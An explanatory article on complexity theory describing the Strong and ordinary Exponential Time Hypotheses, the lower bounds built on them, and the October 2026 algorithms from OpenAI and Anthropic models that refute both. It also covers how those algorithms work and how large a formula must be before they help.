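# The refutation of the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis and what remains of the lower bounds built on it

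## What did the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis say, and how did it limit everyday algorithms?

The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) was a conjecture in computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. It concerned satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. SETH held that once the formula is complicated enough, no algorithm is much faster than trying every choice. Impagliazzo and Paturi (1999), in *Complexity of k-SAT*, listed the idea among their open problems. Other researchers then found that it had consequences far outside logic. If SETH was true, the algorithms that students learn for comparing two strings were already about as fast as possible, and so were the standard methods for many problems on graphs.

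The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is false. In October 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic found algorithms that beat exhaustive search on every kind of formula the hypothesis covered. Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the same algorithms refute a weaker conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). The results built on these two hypotheses relied on them indirectly, and how many of those results also fail depends on how they used the hypotheses.

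### Formulas, clauses and the exponents s_k

Satisfiability algorithms usually work on formulas in conjunctive normal form (CNF). A literal is a variable or its negation. A clause joins literals with OR, and the formula joins clauses with AND, so a satisfying assignment must make at least one literal true in every clause. The width of a clause is the number of literals in it. For a fixed number k, k-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment satisfies a formula whose clauses all have width at most k. CNF-SAT is the same problem with no limit on the width. Throughout, n is the number of variables and m is the number of clauses.

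Exhaustive search checks all 2^n assignments against the formula. Forty variables give about 1.1 trillion assignments, and each additional variable doubles the count.

In 1997, Paturi, Pudlák and Zane found a better algorithm for each fixed k. It takes about 2^((1-1/k)n) steps, which is 2^(0.67n) for 3-SAT, 2^(0.9n) for 10-SAT and 2^(0.99n) for 100-SAT. Later work lowered these numbers. For 3-SAT, the last record listed in the Max Planck Institute's lecture notes on fine-grained complexity theory is 1.3071^n, or roughly 2^(0.386n). But until 2026, every known algorithm's savings shrank towards zero as the clauses got wider.

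Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced a notation for the best possible exponents. Let s_k be the smallest constant c such that k-SAT has an algorithm running in about 2^(cn) steps. (Strictly it is an infimum: algorithms may come as close to s_k as one likes without any single one reaching it. In particular, s_k = 0 means that k-SAT has an algorithm running in time 2^(δn) for every δ > 0, however small.) A formula with clauses of width at most 3 also counts as a formula with clauses of width at most 4, so the numbers s_3, s_4, s_5 and so on never go down. None of them exceeds 1, because exhaustive search is always available. They therefore approach a limit, s_∞. Both hypotheses are statements about this sequence:

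- **ETH**: s_3 > 0. Some constant c > 0 exists such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(cn).
- **SETH**: s_k tends to 1. For every ε > 0 there is a k such that no algorithm solves k-SAT in time 2^((1-ε)n).

SETH ruled out any fixed saving in the exponent of 2^n that holds for k-SAT at every clause width k. A method that solved k-SAT in time 2^(0.99n) for every k, whether 3, 30 or 3,000, would have refuted it. SETH allowed faster algorithms for any particular width, so the records for 3-SAT never threatened it.

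### What people had to go on

ETH had some theoretical support from the start. In *Which Problems Have Strongly Exponential Complexity?*, Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane (2001) proved that if any one problem in a family that includes 3-SAT, graph colouring, Independent Set, Vertex Cover and Clique can be solved in subexponential time, meaning time 2^(δn) for every δ > 0, then they all can. Decades of failure to find such an algorithm for any one of these problems therefore counted as evidence about all of them. Impagliazzo and Paturi considered this "at least intuitive evidence" for ETH.

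The case for SETH was weaker. The main theorem of the 1999 paper is that if ETH holds, then s_k ≤ (1 - d/k)·s_∞ for some constant d > 0, so the exponents keep increasing as clauses get wider. The proof reduces the number of variables by making the clauses wider. Suppose a formula has exactly one satisfying assignment. Flipping any variable x in that assignment must break some clause in which the literal of x is the only true one, so the values of the other variables in the clause determine x. Now put each of the n variables into a set B with probability 1/k and into a set A otherwise. On average, the values in A determine at least n/(ek) of the variables in B, where e ≈ 2.718. Impagliazzo and Paturi replace those variables by expressions in the others. This gives a collection of formulas with fewer variables and much wider clauses, so an algorithm for wide clauses gives a somewhat faster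 algorithm for narrow ones. Formulas with many solutions need a further argument.

The d/k gap in this theorem has the same form as the 1/k saving in the algorithms of the time, which suggests that s_∞ = 1, but the theorem doesn't prove this, and s_∞ could still have been 0.5. Impagliazzo and Paturi only asked for evidence that s_∞ = 1, assuming ETH. They later wrote only that their result "tempts one to posit" SETH (Impagliazzo and Paturi, 2013).

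Some specialists doubted SETH. In *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, a talk from the mid-2010s, Ryan Williams said "I believe SETH is false" and conceded that this was the minority opinion. Williams joked that there was no chance of being proved wrong within a lifetime; a proof of SETH would also prove P ≠ NP. Most of the talk is a history of failed attempts to refute SETH, several of which produced other results, including the first algorithm to beat the cubic bound for shortest paths between all pairs of nodes by more than any power of a logarithm.

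### Why the fall of ETH brings down SETH

ETH is about clauses of width 3 and SETH is about the limit of very wide clauses, but the two are connected because if s_3 = 0, then s_k = 0 for every k. If 3-SAT could be solved in subexponential time, for example, then so could 1,000-SAT.

The natural way to prove this is to rewrite wide clauses as narrow ones. With two new variables y and z, the clause (a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ d ∨ e) becomes

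(a ∨ b ∨ y) ∧ (¬y ∨ c ∨ z) ∧ (¬z ∨ d ∨ e).

If all five original literals are false, the first part requires y to be true, the second then requires z to be true, and the third fails. If any of the five is true, some choice of y and z satisfies all three parts. In general, a clause of width k turns into k-2 clauses of width 3, using k-3 new variables.

Converting a k-SAT formula to 3-SAT can add too many variables for a fast 3-SAT algorithm to help. A formula on n variables can have on the order of n^k different clauses of width k. For n = 100 and k = 5, that is about 2.4 billion clauses, and rewriting them all as clauses of width 3 adds 4.8 billion variables to the original 100. The 3-SAT algorithm's running time depends on the number of variables in the new formula, so a bound of 2^(δ × 4.8 billion) is useless for solving the original one.

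The remedy is the sparsification lemma, which Impagliazzo and colleagues proved for this purpose:

> For every ε > 0 and every k there is a constant C such that any k-CNF formula on n variables is equivalent to an OR of at most 2^(εn) k-CNF formulas, each with at most Cn clauses. An algorithm can produce these formulas in time 2^(εn), up to a polynomial factor.

One dense formula becomes a list of sparse ones, and the original is satisfiable exactly when at least one formula on the list is. The lecture notes of MIT's *Fine-Grained Algorithms and Complexity* (2024) illustrate this with two clauses that share a literal, (x ∨ y ∨ z) and (x ∨ y′ ∨ z′). If x is true, both clauses disappear, and if x is false, they shrink to (y ∨ z) and (y′ ∨ z′). The full algorithm looks for a large group of clauses of the same length that share a part, called the heart, and branches on it. In one branch, some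 literal of the heart is true, so the heart becomes a clause and makes the whole group redundant. In the other, every literal of the heart is false, and many clauses get shorter at once. When no large group remains, no literal can occur in many clauses, so the formula is sparse.

The hard part is to show that this branching does not produce too many formulas. Every path through the tree of choices has length proportional to n. Few of the branches along any path shorten clauses, because each one that does creates many short clauses, and the number that can arise is limited. A path can therefore be written as a string of zeros and ones in which the ones mark these rare branches, and there are far fewer strings with so few ones than strings of that length. With suitable constants, the number of formulas stays below 2^(εn).

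According to the MIT notes, nobody expects to get a single sparse formula in polynomial time, because that would put coNP inside NP/poly, a collapse of complexity classes that most theorists consider very unlikely. A small exponential number of formulas is a compromise, but it is good enough.

The proof that SETH implies ETH follows the MIT notes and now only requires choosing constants in the right order. Suppose s_3 = 0. Fix a width k and a target exponent γ > 0, as small as desired.

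1. Apply the sparsification lemma with ε = γ/2. This gives at most 2^(γn/2) formulas with at most Cn clauses each, where C depends on k and γ but not on n.
2. Rewrite each of them with clauses of width 3. Each now has at most n + (k-3)Cn variables, which is less than kCn.
3. Since s_3 = 0, 3-SAT on N variables has an algorithm that takes time 2^(δN) for δ = γ/(2kC). On each formula it takes at most 2^(δkCn) = 2^(γn/2).

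The total is 2^(γn/2) × 2^(γn/2) = 2^(γn), up to polynomial factors. Since γ was arbitrary, s_k = 0. This holds for every k, so the limit s_∞ is also 0, the lowest possible value, whereas SETH needs it to be 1. A subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT would therefore refute SETH. While both hypotheses stood, it was an open problem whether the failure of SETH would also imply the failure of ETH. It was quite conceivable that SETH would fail alone, with s_∞ at 0.9, for example, and ETH intact.

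The constant C grows with the clause width k, as (k/ε)^O(k) according to the MIT notes, so the argument works only when k is fixed in advance. Cygan, Dell and colleagues (2012) gave this as the reason for stating SETH in terms of k-SAT, since the sparsification lemma is available for each fixed k but may have no counterpart for formulas with clauses of any width. They also noted that SETH implies the corresponding hypothesis for CNF-SAT, but they did not know whether the converse holds. The CNF-SAT hypothesis is that no algorithm solves the problem in time 2^((1-ε)n) times a polynomial in m for any ε > 0. The refutation of SETH therefore does not refute the CNF-SAT hypothesis.

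Sparsification also made ETH useful for proving lower bounds on other problems. The textbook reduction from 3-SAT to Independent Set (find a large set of vertices with no edges between them) creates three vertices for every clause, so the graph has 3m vertices. In a dense formula m can be as large as n^3, and a 2^(δ × 3m) algorithm gives no useful bound for 3-SAT. After sparsification m is proportional to n, so a subexponential algorithm for Independent Set gives one for 3-SAT. This result is a conditional lower bound, which is a proof that a faster algorithm for one problem would contradict a hypothesis about another. The proof remains valid even if the hypothesis is false, but whether it shows that Independent Set is actually hard depends on whether the hypothesis is true.

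### From exponential time to quadratic time

Independent Set has no known polynomial algorithm, but most everyday computing involves problems that have one. For these, the practical question is whether the running time can be reduced, for example from n^2 to n^1.5. In *Some Open Problems in Fine-Grained Complexity*, Virginia Vassilevska Williams describes the field that grew up around this question as the study of problems that a simple method solves in time a(n), and for which decades of work have produced no algorithm that runs in time a(n)^(1-ε) for any ε > 0.

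NP-completeness is too coarse for this because it treats all polynomial running times alike. A fine-grained reduction instead translates one problem into another while keeping track of the exponent in the running time. As defined in *Fine-Grained Algorithms and Complexity* (Vassilevska Williams, 2016), a problem A with standard running time a(n) reduces to a problem B with standard running time b(n) if any algorithm for B in time b(n)^(1-ε), for some ε > 0, yields an algorithm for A in time a(n)^(1-ε′), for some ε′ > 0. A and B need not be similarly difficult, so a(n) can be 2^n while b(n) is n^2, as long as the reduction turns a small instance of A into an enormous instance of B.

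Ryan Williams gave the first reduction to exploit this in *A new algorithm for optimal constraint satisfaction and its implications* (2004 report, 2005 journal paper). The target of the reduction is now known as Orthogonal Vectors (OV). Given two lists of N vectors of zeros and ones, all of dimension d, the problem is to decide whether some vector from the first list and some vector from the second have inner product zero, meaning that they never both have a 1 in the same position. Comparing every pair takes about N^2·d steps. An algorithm for a problem like this is truly subquadratic if it runs in time O(N^(2-ε)) for some fixed ε > 0, so saving only logarithmic factors is not enough.

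Williams called the technique "split and list". Split the n variables of a formula into two halves. List all 2^(n/2) assignments to each half. For each half-assignment, write down a vector with one position per clause: 0 if the half-assignment already satisfies the clause, and 1 if it leaves the clause still to satisfy. Each vector is a record of unfinished business. When two half-assignments meet, the clauses that remain false are the ones where both vectors have a 1, and the inner product counts them. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some pair has inner product zero. (Williams first put this in terms of sets, asking whether the clauses that one half misses all lie among those that the other half satisfies, and then observed that the two formulations are equivalent.)

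A small formula from Zhou (2026), in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*, is enough to see the whole construction. It has four variables and three clauses:

(x1 ∨ y1) ∧ (¬x1 ∨ y2) ∧ (x2 ∨ ¬y1).

Put x1 and x2 in one half and y1 and y2 in the other. The half-assignment x1 = 0, x2 = 1 fails to satisfy the first clause, satisfies the second through ¬x1 and satisfies the third through x2, so its vector is (1,0,0). The half-assignment y1 = 1, y2 = 0 satisfies only the first clause and has the vector (0,1,1). Their inner product is 0, and together they do satisfy the formula. Here are all sixteen combinations, with the inner product in each cell:

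| | y1y2 = 00: (1,1,0) | y1y2 = 01: (1,0,0) | y1y2 = 10: (0,1,1) | y1y2 = 11: (0,0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1x2 = 00: (1,0,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x1x2 = 01: (1,0,0) | 1 | 1 | **0** | **0** |
| x1x2 = 10: (0,1,1) | 1 | **0** | 2 | 1 |
| x1x2 = 11: (0,1,0) | 1 | **0** | 1 | **0** |

The five zeros correspond to the five satisfying assignments. The 2 comes from the assignment x1 = 1, x2 = 0, y1 = 1, y2 = 0, which makes both the second and third clauses false.

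With four variables this is a roundabout way to do exhaustive search, and with more variables it still is, as long as one compares all pairs. For n = 40 each list has 2^20 vectors, a little over a million, and the million times a million pairs are the same 1.1 trillion assignments as before. The gain would come from a better algorithm for OV. Suppose somebody found one that runs in time N^1.9. Since N = 2^(n/2), it would solve the original formula in time

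(2^(n/2))^1.9 = 2^(0.95n).

At 40 variables that is 2^38 steps instead of 2^40, which is only four times faster. At 400 variables the factor is 2^20, about a million, although neither computation would ever finish. SETH is about the exponent, so an exponent of 0.95 that does not depend on k refutes it. Logarithmic savings do not refute SETH. The logarithm of N is n/2, so dividing N^2 by a power of log N only divides 2^n by a polynomial in n.

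The vectors' dimension equals the number of clauses, which may be very large in a k-CNF formula. The sparsification lemma helps again. Making the formula sparse multiplies the running time by 2^(0.01n) and reduces the dimension to Cn, which is 2C·log N. The whole computation then takes 2^(0.96n) time for every k, so SETH implies that OV is hard even when the vectors are very short compared with the lists. If the OV algorithm also handles longer vectors, with a running time that grows only polynomially in d, the reduction needs no sparsification and applies to clauses of any width. This difference matters a good deal now that SETH has been refuted.

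Williams's 2004 report describes the theorem as evidence either that the quadratic algorithm is hard to improve or that satisfiability can be solved much faster than 2^n. Most of the field came to prefer the first, pessimistic reading. The theorem works in only one direction. A fast algorithm for OV yields a fast algorithm for satisfiability, but a fast algorithm for k-SAT does not help with two arbitrary lists of vectors. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth for Hyperclique and Orthogonal Vectors* (Chukhin, 2026) notes that the algorithms of October 2026 are not known to give any truly subquadratic algorithm for OV.

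### How the programme spread

After Williams reduced satisfiability to OV, researchers rarely had to start from formulas. They could show that a quadratic algorithm was optimal under SETH by encoding two lists of vectors as an instance of their own problem.

The first additions were close to satisfiability or to graph theory. *On the possibility of faster SAT algorithms* (2010), by Pǎtraşcu and Williams, considered k-Dominating Set, which asks for k vertices that between them are adjacent to all the others. An O(n^(k-ε)) algorithm for this problem, for any k ≥ 3, would improve on the best known algorithms for CNF-SAT. So would a truly subquadratic algorithm for 2-SAT with about n clauses, two of which may have any length. Plain 2-SAT takes linear time, so allowing two long clauses is apparently enough to raise the time needed to essentially quadratic. Roditty and Vassilevska Williams then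 studied the diameter of a graph, the largest distance between any two vertices. According to a list of open problems from a workshop at Dagstuhl, they showed that under SETH, even estimating the diameter of a sparse graph to within a factor better than 3/2 takes essentially quadratic time.

In 2014 and 2015, researchers proved similar lower bounds based on SETH for problems on curves and strings. Bringmann proved one for the Fréchet distance, a measure of how similar two curves are, and Backurs and Indyk proved one for edit distance, the number of single-letter changes that turn one string into another. Abboud, Backurs and Vassilevska Williams, and independently Bringmann and Künnemann, covered the longest common subsequence of two strings and dynamic time warping, which compares recordings made at different speeds. These problems all have short quadratic algorithms that undergraduates learn.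 For decades nobody had managed to lower the exponent, and SETH gave the first explanation of why. In a 2018 talk titled *Fine-grained Algorithms and Complexity*, Vassilevska Williams described research on SETH-based bounds as flourishing, and Abboud, Bringmann and colleagues (2018) called the hypothesis "a cornerstone of contemporary algorithm design".

SETH also gave lower bounds for problems that take exponential time. Many hard graph problems become tractable on graphs of small treewidth, a number that measures how far a graph is from being a tree. Independent Set, for instance, takes time 2^t times a polynomial on a graph of treewidth t. Lokshtanov, Marx and Saurabh showed in 2011 that under SETH the base 2 cannot be lowered, and they found similar exact bases for several other problems. ETH, a weaker hypothesis, gave rougher bounds but more of them. For example, Fortnow mentions that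 under ETH, finding a clique of size k, a set of k vertices that are all adjacent to one another, takes time n^(ck) for some constant c > 0, so the exponent of exhaustive search is optimal up to a constant factor. Nobody seems to have an exact count of the results that rest on ETH, but Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, put it at "hundreds if not thousands".

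## How was the hypothesis refuted, and how far does the algorithm reach?

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved ETH false, and Anthropic posted its own proof the next day. Both companies' models had found their arguments on 16 October. The Chinese news report *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (张, 2026) says that OpenAI's model first wrote its refutation in ordinary mathematical prose, and that a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, followed a day later. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic credits the core algorithm to an internal Claude model, which found it in 14 million tokens of output with no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

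OpenAI also tried a new way of releasing the result. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and explains that the company asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. For ETH these experts are Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis, and Ryan Williams. As 张 reports, the three wrote in an open letter that nobody should take their involvement as certification, and that a result this important needs careful independent examination by people who can rebuild and challenge it.

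The Lean proofs are the main reason to be confident in the result. People only have to check that the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean. Szeider did this for OpenAI's version in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that it correctly states the intended result, with a bound that is weaker than the paper's but still subexponential. Lance Fortnow, on Computational Complexity, calls it "slightly weaker". Anthropic's abstract mentions a formalization in Lean 4 without giving its bound. The Lean development does contain an algorithm that counts satisfying assignments of 3-SAT formulas, because Tulsyan derived explicit input sizes from it, as Majdoddin reports in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026). These differences don't matter for ETH, because any subexponential bound refutes it.

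### The theorem

OpenAI's paper proves the following:

> For every fixed k, a deterministic algorithm counts the satisfying assignments of a k-CNF formula with n variables and m clauses in time (n+m)^O(1) · 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

The constants hidden in both O's may depend on k. Counting the satisfying assignments is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, so the theorem is stronger than the refutation needed. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) adds that the algorithm uses only polynomial space and that the factor log log n disappears if the number of clauses is at most a constant times n.

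Anthropic's theorem has nearly the same form, but its bounds include k explicitly. As Majdoddin states it, the algorithm takes time 2^(O(k² n log log n / √log n)) for n variables and 2^(O(km / √log m)) for m clauses.

Up to a constant factor, the exponent is n/f(n), where f(n) = √(log n) / log log n. Since f(n) grows without limit, the running time eventually drops below 2^(δn) for every δ > 0, so s_k = 0 for every k. But f grows extremely slowly. If we use base-2 logarithms and assume the constant is 1, f is about 1.3 for n = 2^64 and only 3.2 for n = 2^1024, which is far more variables than there are atoms in the observable universe.

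### From a formula to a network of tables

Both proofs begin with sparsification. Since the aim is to count solutions, they need a version of the sparsification lemma in which the sparse formulas' solution counts add up to the original formula's.

OpenAI's main argument then limits how often each variable occurs. Suppose x occurs s times. Replace its occurrences by s different copies, x1 to xs, and add the clauses

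(¬x1 ∨ x2) ∧ (¬x2 ∨ x3) ∧ … ∧ (¬xs ∨ x1).

If any copy is true, the next must be true, and so on around the cycle, so all copies have the same value. Every copy occurs three times, once in an original clause and twice in the cycle, and the number of satisfying assignments has not changed. Because the original formula was sparse, the number of variables grows only by a constant factor.

Each clause gets a score of 1 if an assignment satisfies it and 0 if not. The product of all the scores is 1 for a satisfying assignment and 0 for any other, so summing these products over all 2^n assignments gives the number of solutions. Counting would take far fewer steps if the formula split into two halves with no variable in common. For 100 variables, one could then count the solutions of each half in at most 2^50 steps and multiply the two counts. Hard formulas don't split this way. In a random formula,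 a large share of the clauses contain variables from both halves, however the variables are divided.

Anthropic's algorithm handles these connections by turning the problem into what Majdoddin calls a clique sum. Take K nodes and join every pair of them by an edge. Each edge carries a string of λ bits, and each node has a table that gives a number for every combination of strings on its edges. The task is to compute

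Z = Σ W_1(strings at node 1) × … × W_K(strings at node K),

where the sum runs over all possible strings on all the edges. Roughly speaking, each node stands for a group of clauses, its table records which settings satisfy them, and the edges make sure that different groups agree about the variables they share.

One can evaluate such a sum by repeatedly merging two nodes, which means multiplying their tables and summing over the strings on the edge between them to get one larger table. The order of the merges determines how large the tables become, and when all K nodes are connected to each other, every order produces a huge table at some point. If S is the total number of bits on the edges, exhaustive search takes 2^S steps, and for large K the best single order takes about 2^(4S/9). This speedup doesn't help with satisfiability, because the network for a formula has many more edge bits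 than the formula has variables.

### Where the saving comes from

Anthropic's algorithm gets around this by splitting the sum into parts and evaluating different parts in different orders. To do so it has to rewrite the sum in a form that it can split, and identities with minus signs make this possible. A very small one is

ac + bd = ad + bc + (a − b)(c − d).

With a = 3, b = 2, c = 5 and d = 7, the left side is 15 + 14 = 29 and the right side is 21 + 10 − 2 = 29. The identity replaces the original pairs (a with c, b with d) with the preferred ones (a with d, b with c) and adds a single correction.

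Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, uses a version of this for matrices, called the swap identity, and notes that its smallest case also appears in an appendix to Anthropic's paper. The benefit shows up in sums in which two indices are entangled. Let i and j each be 1 or 2, and consider the sum of the four terms a_ij · b_i · c_j · d_ij:

a_11 b_1 c_1 d_11 + a_12 b_1 c_2 d_12 + a_21 b_2 c_1 d_21 + a_22 b_2 c_2 d_22.

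The swap identity turns it into three products:

b_1 c_1 (a_11 d_11 + a_12 d_21)
+ b_2 c_2 (a_21 d_12 + a_22 d_22)
+ (a_12 b_1 − a_21 b_2)(c_2 d_12 − c_1 d_21).

Multiplying out confirms that the two expressions are equal. In the top two lines, b and c have the same index, so the best order combines b with c and a with d. In the bottom line, the best order combines a with b and c with d, so no single order suits all three lines.

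The identity leaves three subproblems instead of four. With q values for each index, it leaves q(q+1)/2 instead of q². Applying the q = 2 version t times gives 3^t subproblems instead of 4^t. But at each step the letters become blocks of a larger matrix, so the remaining products take more computation, which cancels most of the gain. In Fischer's own application, a problem about hypergraphs, the improvement is from n^4 to n^3.99999.

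Anthropic's algorithm uses more elaborate identities of this type. In a network of four nodes with N = 2^λ possible strings on each edge, exhaustive search takes N^6 steps. Majdoddin shows that any method takes at least N^4 steps if it uses only one merging order or writes the sum as a list of products with one factor per table. A single round of signed sums takes about N^3.93 steps.

Recursion turns that small advantage into a subexponential algorithm. The algorithm rewrites the agreement conditions on a set of edges as a signed sum, merges groups of nodes in each term and repeats the procedure on the resulting smaller network. According to Majdoddin, each additional level squares the number of nodes the algorithm can handle and multiplies each edge bit's contribution to the running-time exponent by a constant factor, which is 1/√2 for the best identities in Anthropic's paper. This produces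 the square root in the theorem. After t levels, the number of nodes K is a constant raised to the power 2^t, so log K is proportional to 2^t. The contribution per edge bit has fallen by a factor of (√2)^t = √(2^t), which is proportional to √log K. If K is a fixed power of m, the exponent is therefore about m/√log m.

### OpenAI's version

The main text of OpenAI's paper uses a different method, which Dias and Lima explain with an adjustable parameter T. The algorithm changes the formula gradually as T moves away from 0, and at certain values of T the formula nearly splits into independent groups. The count also changes with T, but only as a polynomial, so one can reconstruct its value at T = 0 from its behavior at other values of T.

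Their example is the formula (x1 ∨ x2) ∧ (x2 ∨ x3), which has five satisfying assignments. The two clauses share x2, so they are not independent. Change the second clause so that in place of x2 it uses the mixture (1 − T)x2 + T·x3, and score the clause with ordinary arithmetic, where p ∨ q has the value 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). If x3 = 1, the second clause has score 1 whatever T is, and three settings of x1 and x2 satisfy the first clause. If x3 = 0, the second clause has score (1 − T)x2, so only x2 = 1 contributes, with either value of x1. The total is

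3 + 2(1 − T) = 5 − 2T.

At T = 0 this is the true count. At T = 1 the second clause becomes x3 ∨ x3, and the formula splits into a part on x1 and x2 with three solutions and a part on x3 with one. The total is 3 × 1 = 3. A straight line with slope −2 and height 3 at T = 1 has height 3 − (−2) = 5 at T = 0.

For a hard formula, no value of T removes all the links between groups, so OpenAI's algorithm lets clauses depend on other groups through a few summaries, such as the number of true variables in a group. It tries every combination of values for the summaries, and the groups are independent once these values are fixed. The algorithm also needs derivatives of the polynomial, like the slope in the example. These are slow to compute because the split is exact only at the chosen value of T, not at nearby values. The hard part of the proof is a construction that keeps the running time of all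 these steps low at once. It divides the variables into about √log n / (log log n)² groups. Searching one group exhaustively takes time exponential in the group's size, and this alone gives an exponent of about n(log log n)² / √log n.

This is slightly worse than the bound in the theorem, which OpenAI reaches in Appendix D. The algorithm there contracts a network of tables recursively, much as Anthropic's does, but it still uses interpolation, now in arithmetic modulo a power of 2.

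Fischer considers the two companies' proofs conceptually similar, and the small example suggests why. The reconstruction computes the count as the height at T = 1 minus the slope there, which is also a signed sum of quantities that are easier to compute than the count. The proofs differ mainly in how they find such quantities. Anthropic's algorithm gets them from exact identities between sums, while the algorithm in OpenAI's main text deforms the formula and interpolates.

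Simpler proofs soon followed. Ryan O'Donnell posted an exposition, which Fortnow recommends reading first, and Shiva Kintali simplified OpenAI's argument. Kintali's version combines sparsification, bounded occurrences, a step called spectral replacement and interpolation by rational functions (abstract reproduced in Cook (2026), *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). For every fixed ε > 0, it gives a 3-SAT algorithm that takes time 2^(εn) up to a polynomial factor. The polynomial factor depends on ε, and there is no single formula for the running time as in OpenAI's theorem, but ETH is false exactly when such an algorithm exists for every ε > 0. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they describe as elementary and self-contained. Cook (2026) notes in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that they credit themselves with the main ideas and used ChatGPT extensively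 to explore constructions and write up the proof.

### What happens as the clauses get wider

SETH concerns only fixed clause widths, and for any fixed width k, the saving appears once n is large enough. The CNF-SAT hypothesis and the version of Orthogonal Vectors with longer vectors also involve formulas whose clauses get wider as n grows, so for them it matters how fast k can grow before the saving disappears.

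Anthropic's bound gives an answer, although none of the papers that analyse it seems to write it down. The exponent k² n log log n / √log n, times a constant, stays below n only while k² is smaller than a constant times √log n / log log n. The bound therefore improves on exhaustive search as long as

k(n) ≤ c · (log n)^(1/4) / √(log log n)

for a suitable constant c > 0. If k grows more slowly than this expression, the running time is still 2^(o(n)). If k grows faster, the bound is eventually larger than 2^n and has no content. For k = log n, for instance, the exponent would be n(log n)^1.5 · log log n.

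The fourth root of a logarithm grows very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and c = 1, even n = 2^10,000 allows a width of only 2.7. For formulas with few clauses, the bound 2^(O(km / √log m)) allows larger widths. If m is proportional to n, this bound beats exhaustive search up to a width of about a constant times √log n.

The difference between the two bounds comes from sparsification. A formula with m clauses has up to km literals for the network to connect, which explains the single factor k in the bound for m. A general formula can still have Cn clauses after sparsification, and because C grows fast with k, substituting m = Cn directly would weaken the bound greatly. Both companies' constructions limit this loss with parity checks, which test whether the number of violated clauses in a list is even. A satisfying assignment passes all such checks, and when error-correcting codes are used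 to choose the lists, a modest number of checks is enough to catch the others. Majdoddin finds that, as a result, the factor log log n in the general bound is the logarithm of the density C. This probably accounts for the second factor k as well. The logarithm of C is about k log(k/ε), and ε has to shrink roughly like 1/√log n to keep sparsification from dominating the running time, which makes log C about k log log n.

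OpenAI's theorem gives no comparable width, because its constant depends on k in an unspecified way. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) likewise restates the counting bound only for each fixed clause width. According to Dias and Lima, an earlier form of OpenAI's argument makes some of this dependence explicit, with an exponent of n(log log n)^(k+1) / (log n)^(1/(2k)) times a constant that also depends on k. Even ignoring that constant, the saving disappears when k reaches roughly the square root of log log n / log log log n, far below the widths Anthropic's bound allows.

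These widths only show where the proofs stop giving a saving. Another algorithm, or a better analysis of the same one, might go further. Nothing published so far seems to settle whether a fixed fraction of the exponent can still be saved at widths such as log n, so the CNF-SAT hypothesis has not been refuted.

### When the algorithm beats exhaustive search

The new algorithms are useless in practice. Szeider used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to compute how large a formula must be before the algorithms do anything other than try all assignments. For the main algorithm, the formula must have at least 2^(10^10) variables. For the one in Appendix D, which achieves the bound in the theorem, the variables and clauses together must number at least 2^131071, a number with 39,457 digits. No computer could store a formula that large.

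The number 131,071 comes from a single parameter, which Dias and Lima traced to the start of the recursion in Appendix D. To compute it, the algorithm takes the base-2 logarithm of n + m, rounds it up, multiplies it by 2^(−17) and rounds the result down to a whole number. If the parameter is 0, the recursion can't begin and the algorithm falls back on direct summation. The parameter is at least 1 only when the rounded-up logarithm reaches 2^17 = 131,072, which requires n + m to exceed 2^131,071.

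Even after the recursion starts, the proof doesn't guarantee a running time below 2^n until n is larger still. Dias and Lima first treated the hidden constant as unknown. OpenAI's general bound would fall below 2^n at about 10^32 variables if the constant were 2, about 10^126 if it were 3, and about 10^3517 if it were 10. They then calculated the constant for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable. For random 3-SAT formulas with 4.26 clauses per variable, near the point where such formulas stop being satisfiable, the constant is about 600,000, and the guaranteed running time stays above 2^n until n exceeds 2^(5.3 × 10^11). For any formula of bounded density, n + m must exceed about 2^(10^9) before the proof guarantees a gain over 2^n.

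The true threshold may be even higher. OpenAI's paper lists among its parameters an inequality that holds at the top level of the recursion only when the logarithm of n + m is at least 2^85, about 4 × 10^25. Tulsyan treats this inequality as a condition of the proof and gets a much larger threshold, while Majdoddin gives reasons for setting it aside.

Majdoddin used a stricter test for both algorithms, comparing them with the best known algorithms for the same problem instead of exhaustive search. Majdoddin also looked for improvements that leave the structure of the algorithms intact:

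| Algorithm and type of formula | Size needed, as published | Size needed, after improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, counting for 3-SAT with m = n | 2^33858 clauses | 2^420 clauses |
| Anthropic, any 3-SAT formula | 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables | 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables |
| OpenAI's Appendix D, 3-SAT with m = n | 2^(4.4 × 10^10) clauses | 2^(3.7 × 10^5) clauses |

Majdoddin proved the improvement in the top row. The figures for general formulas are estimates, and Majdoddin could justify but did not prove the improvements to OpenAI's algorithm. The published figures include only the main term of each running time, so the actual sizes could be larger. Even 2^420 is about 10^126, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

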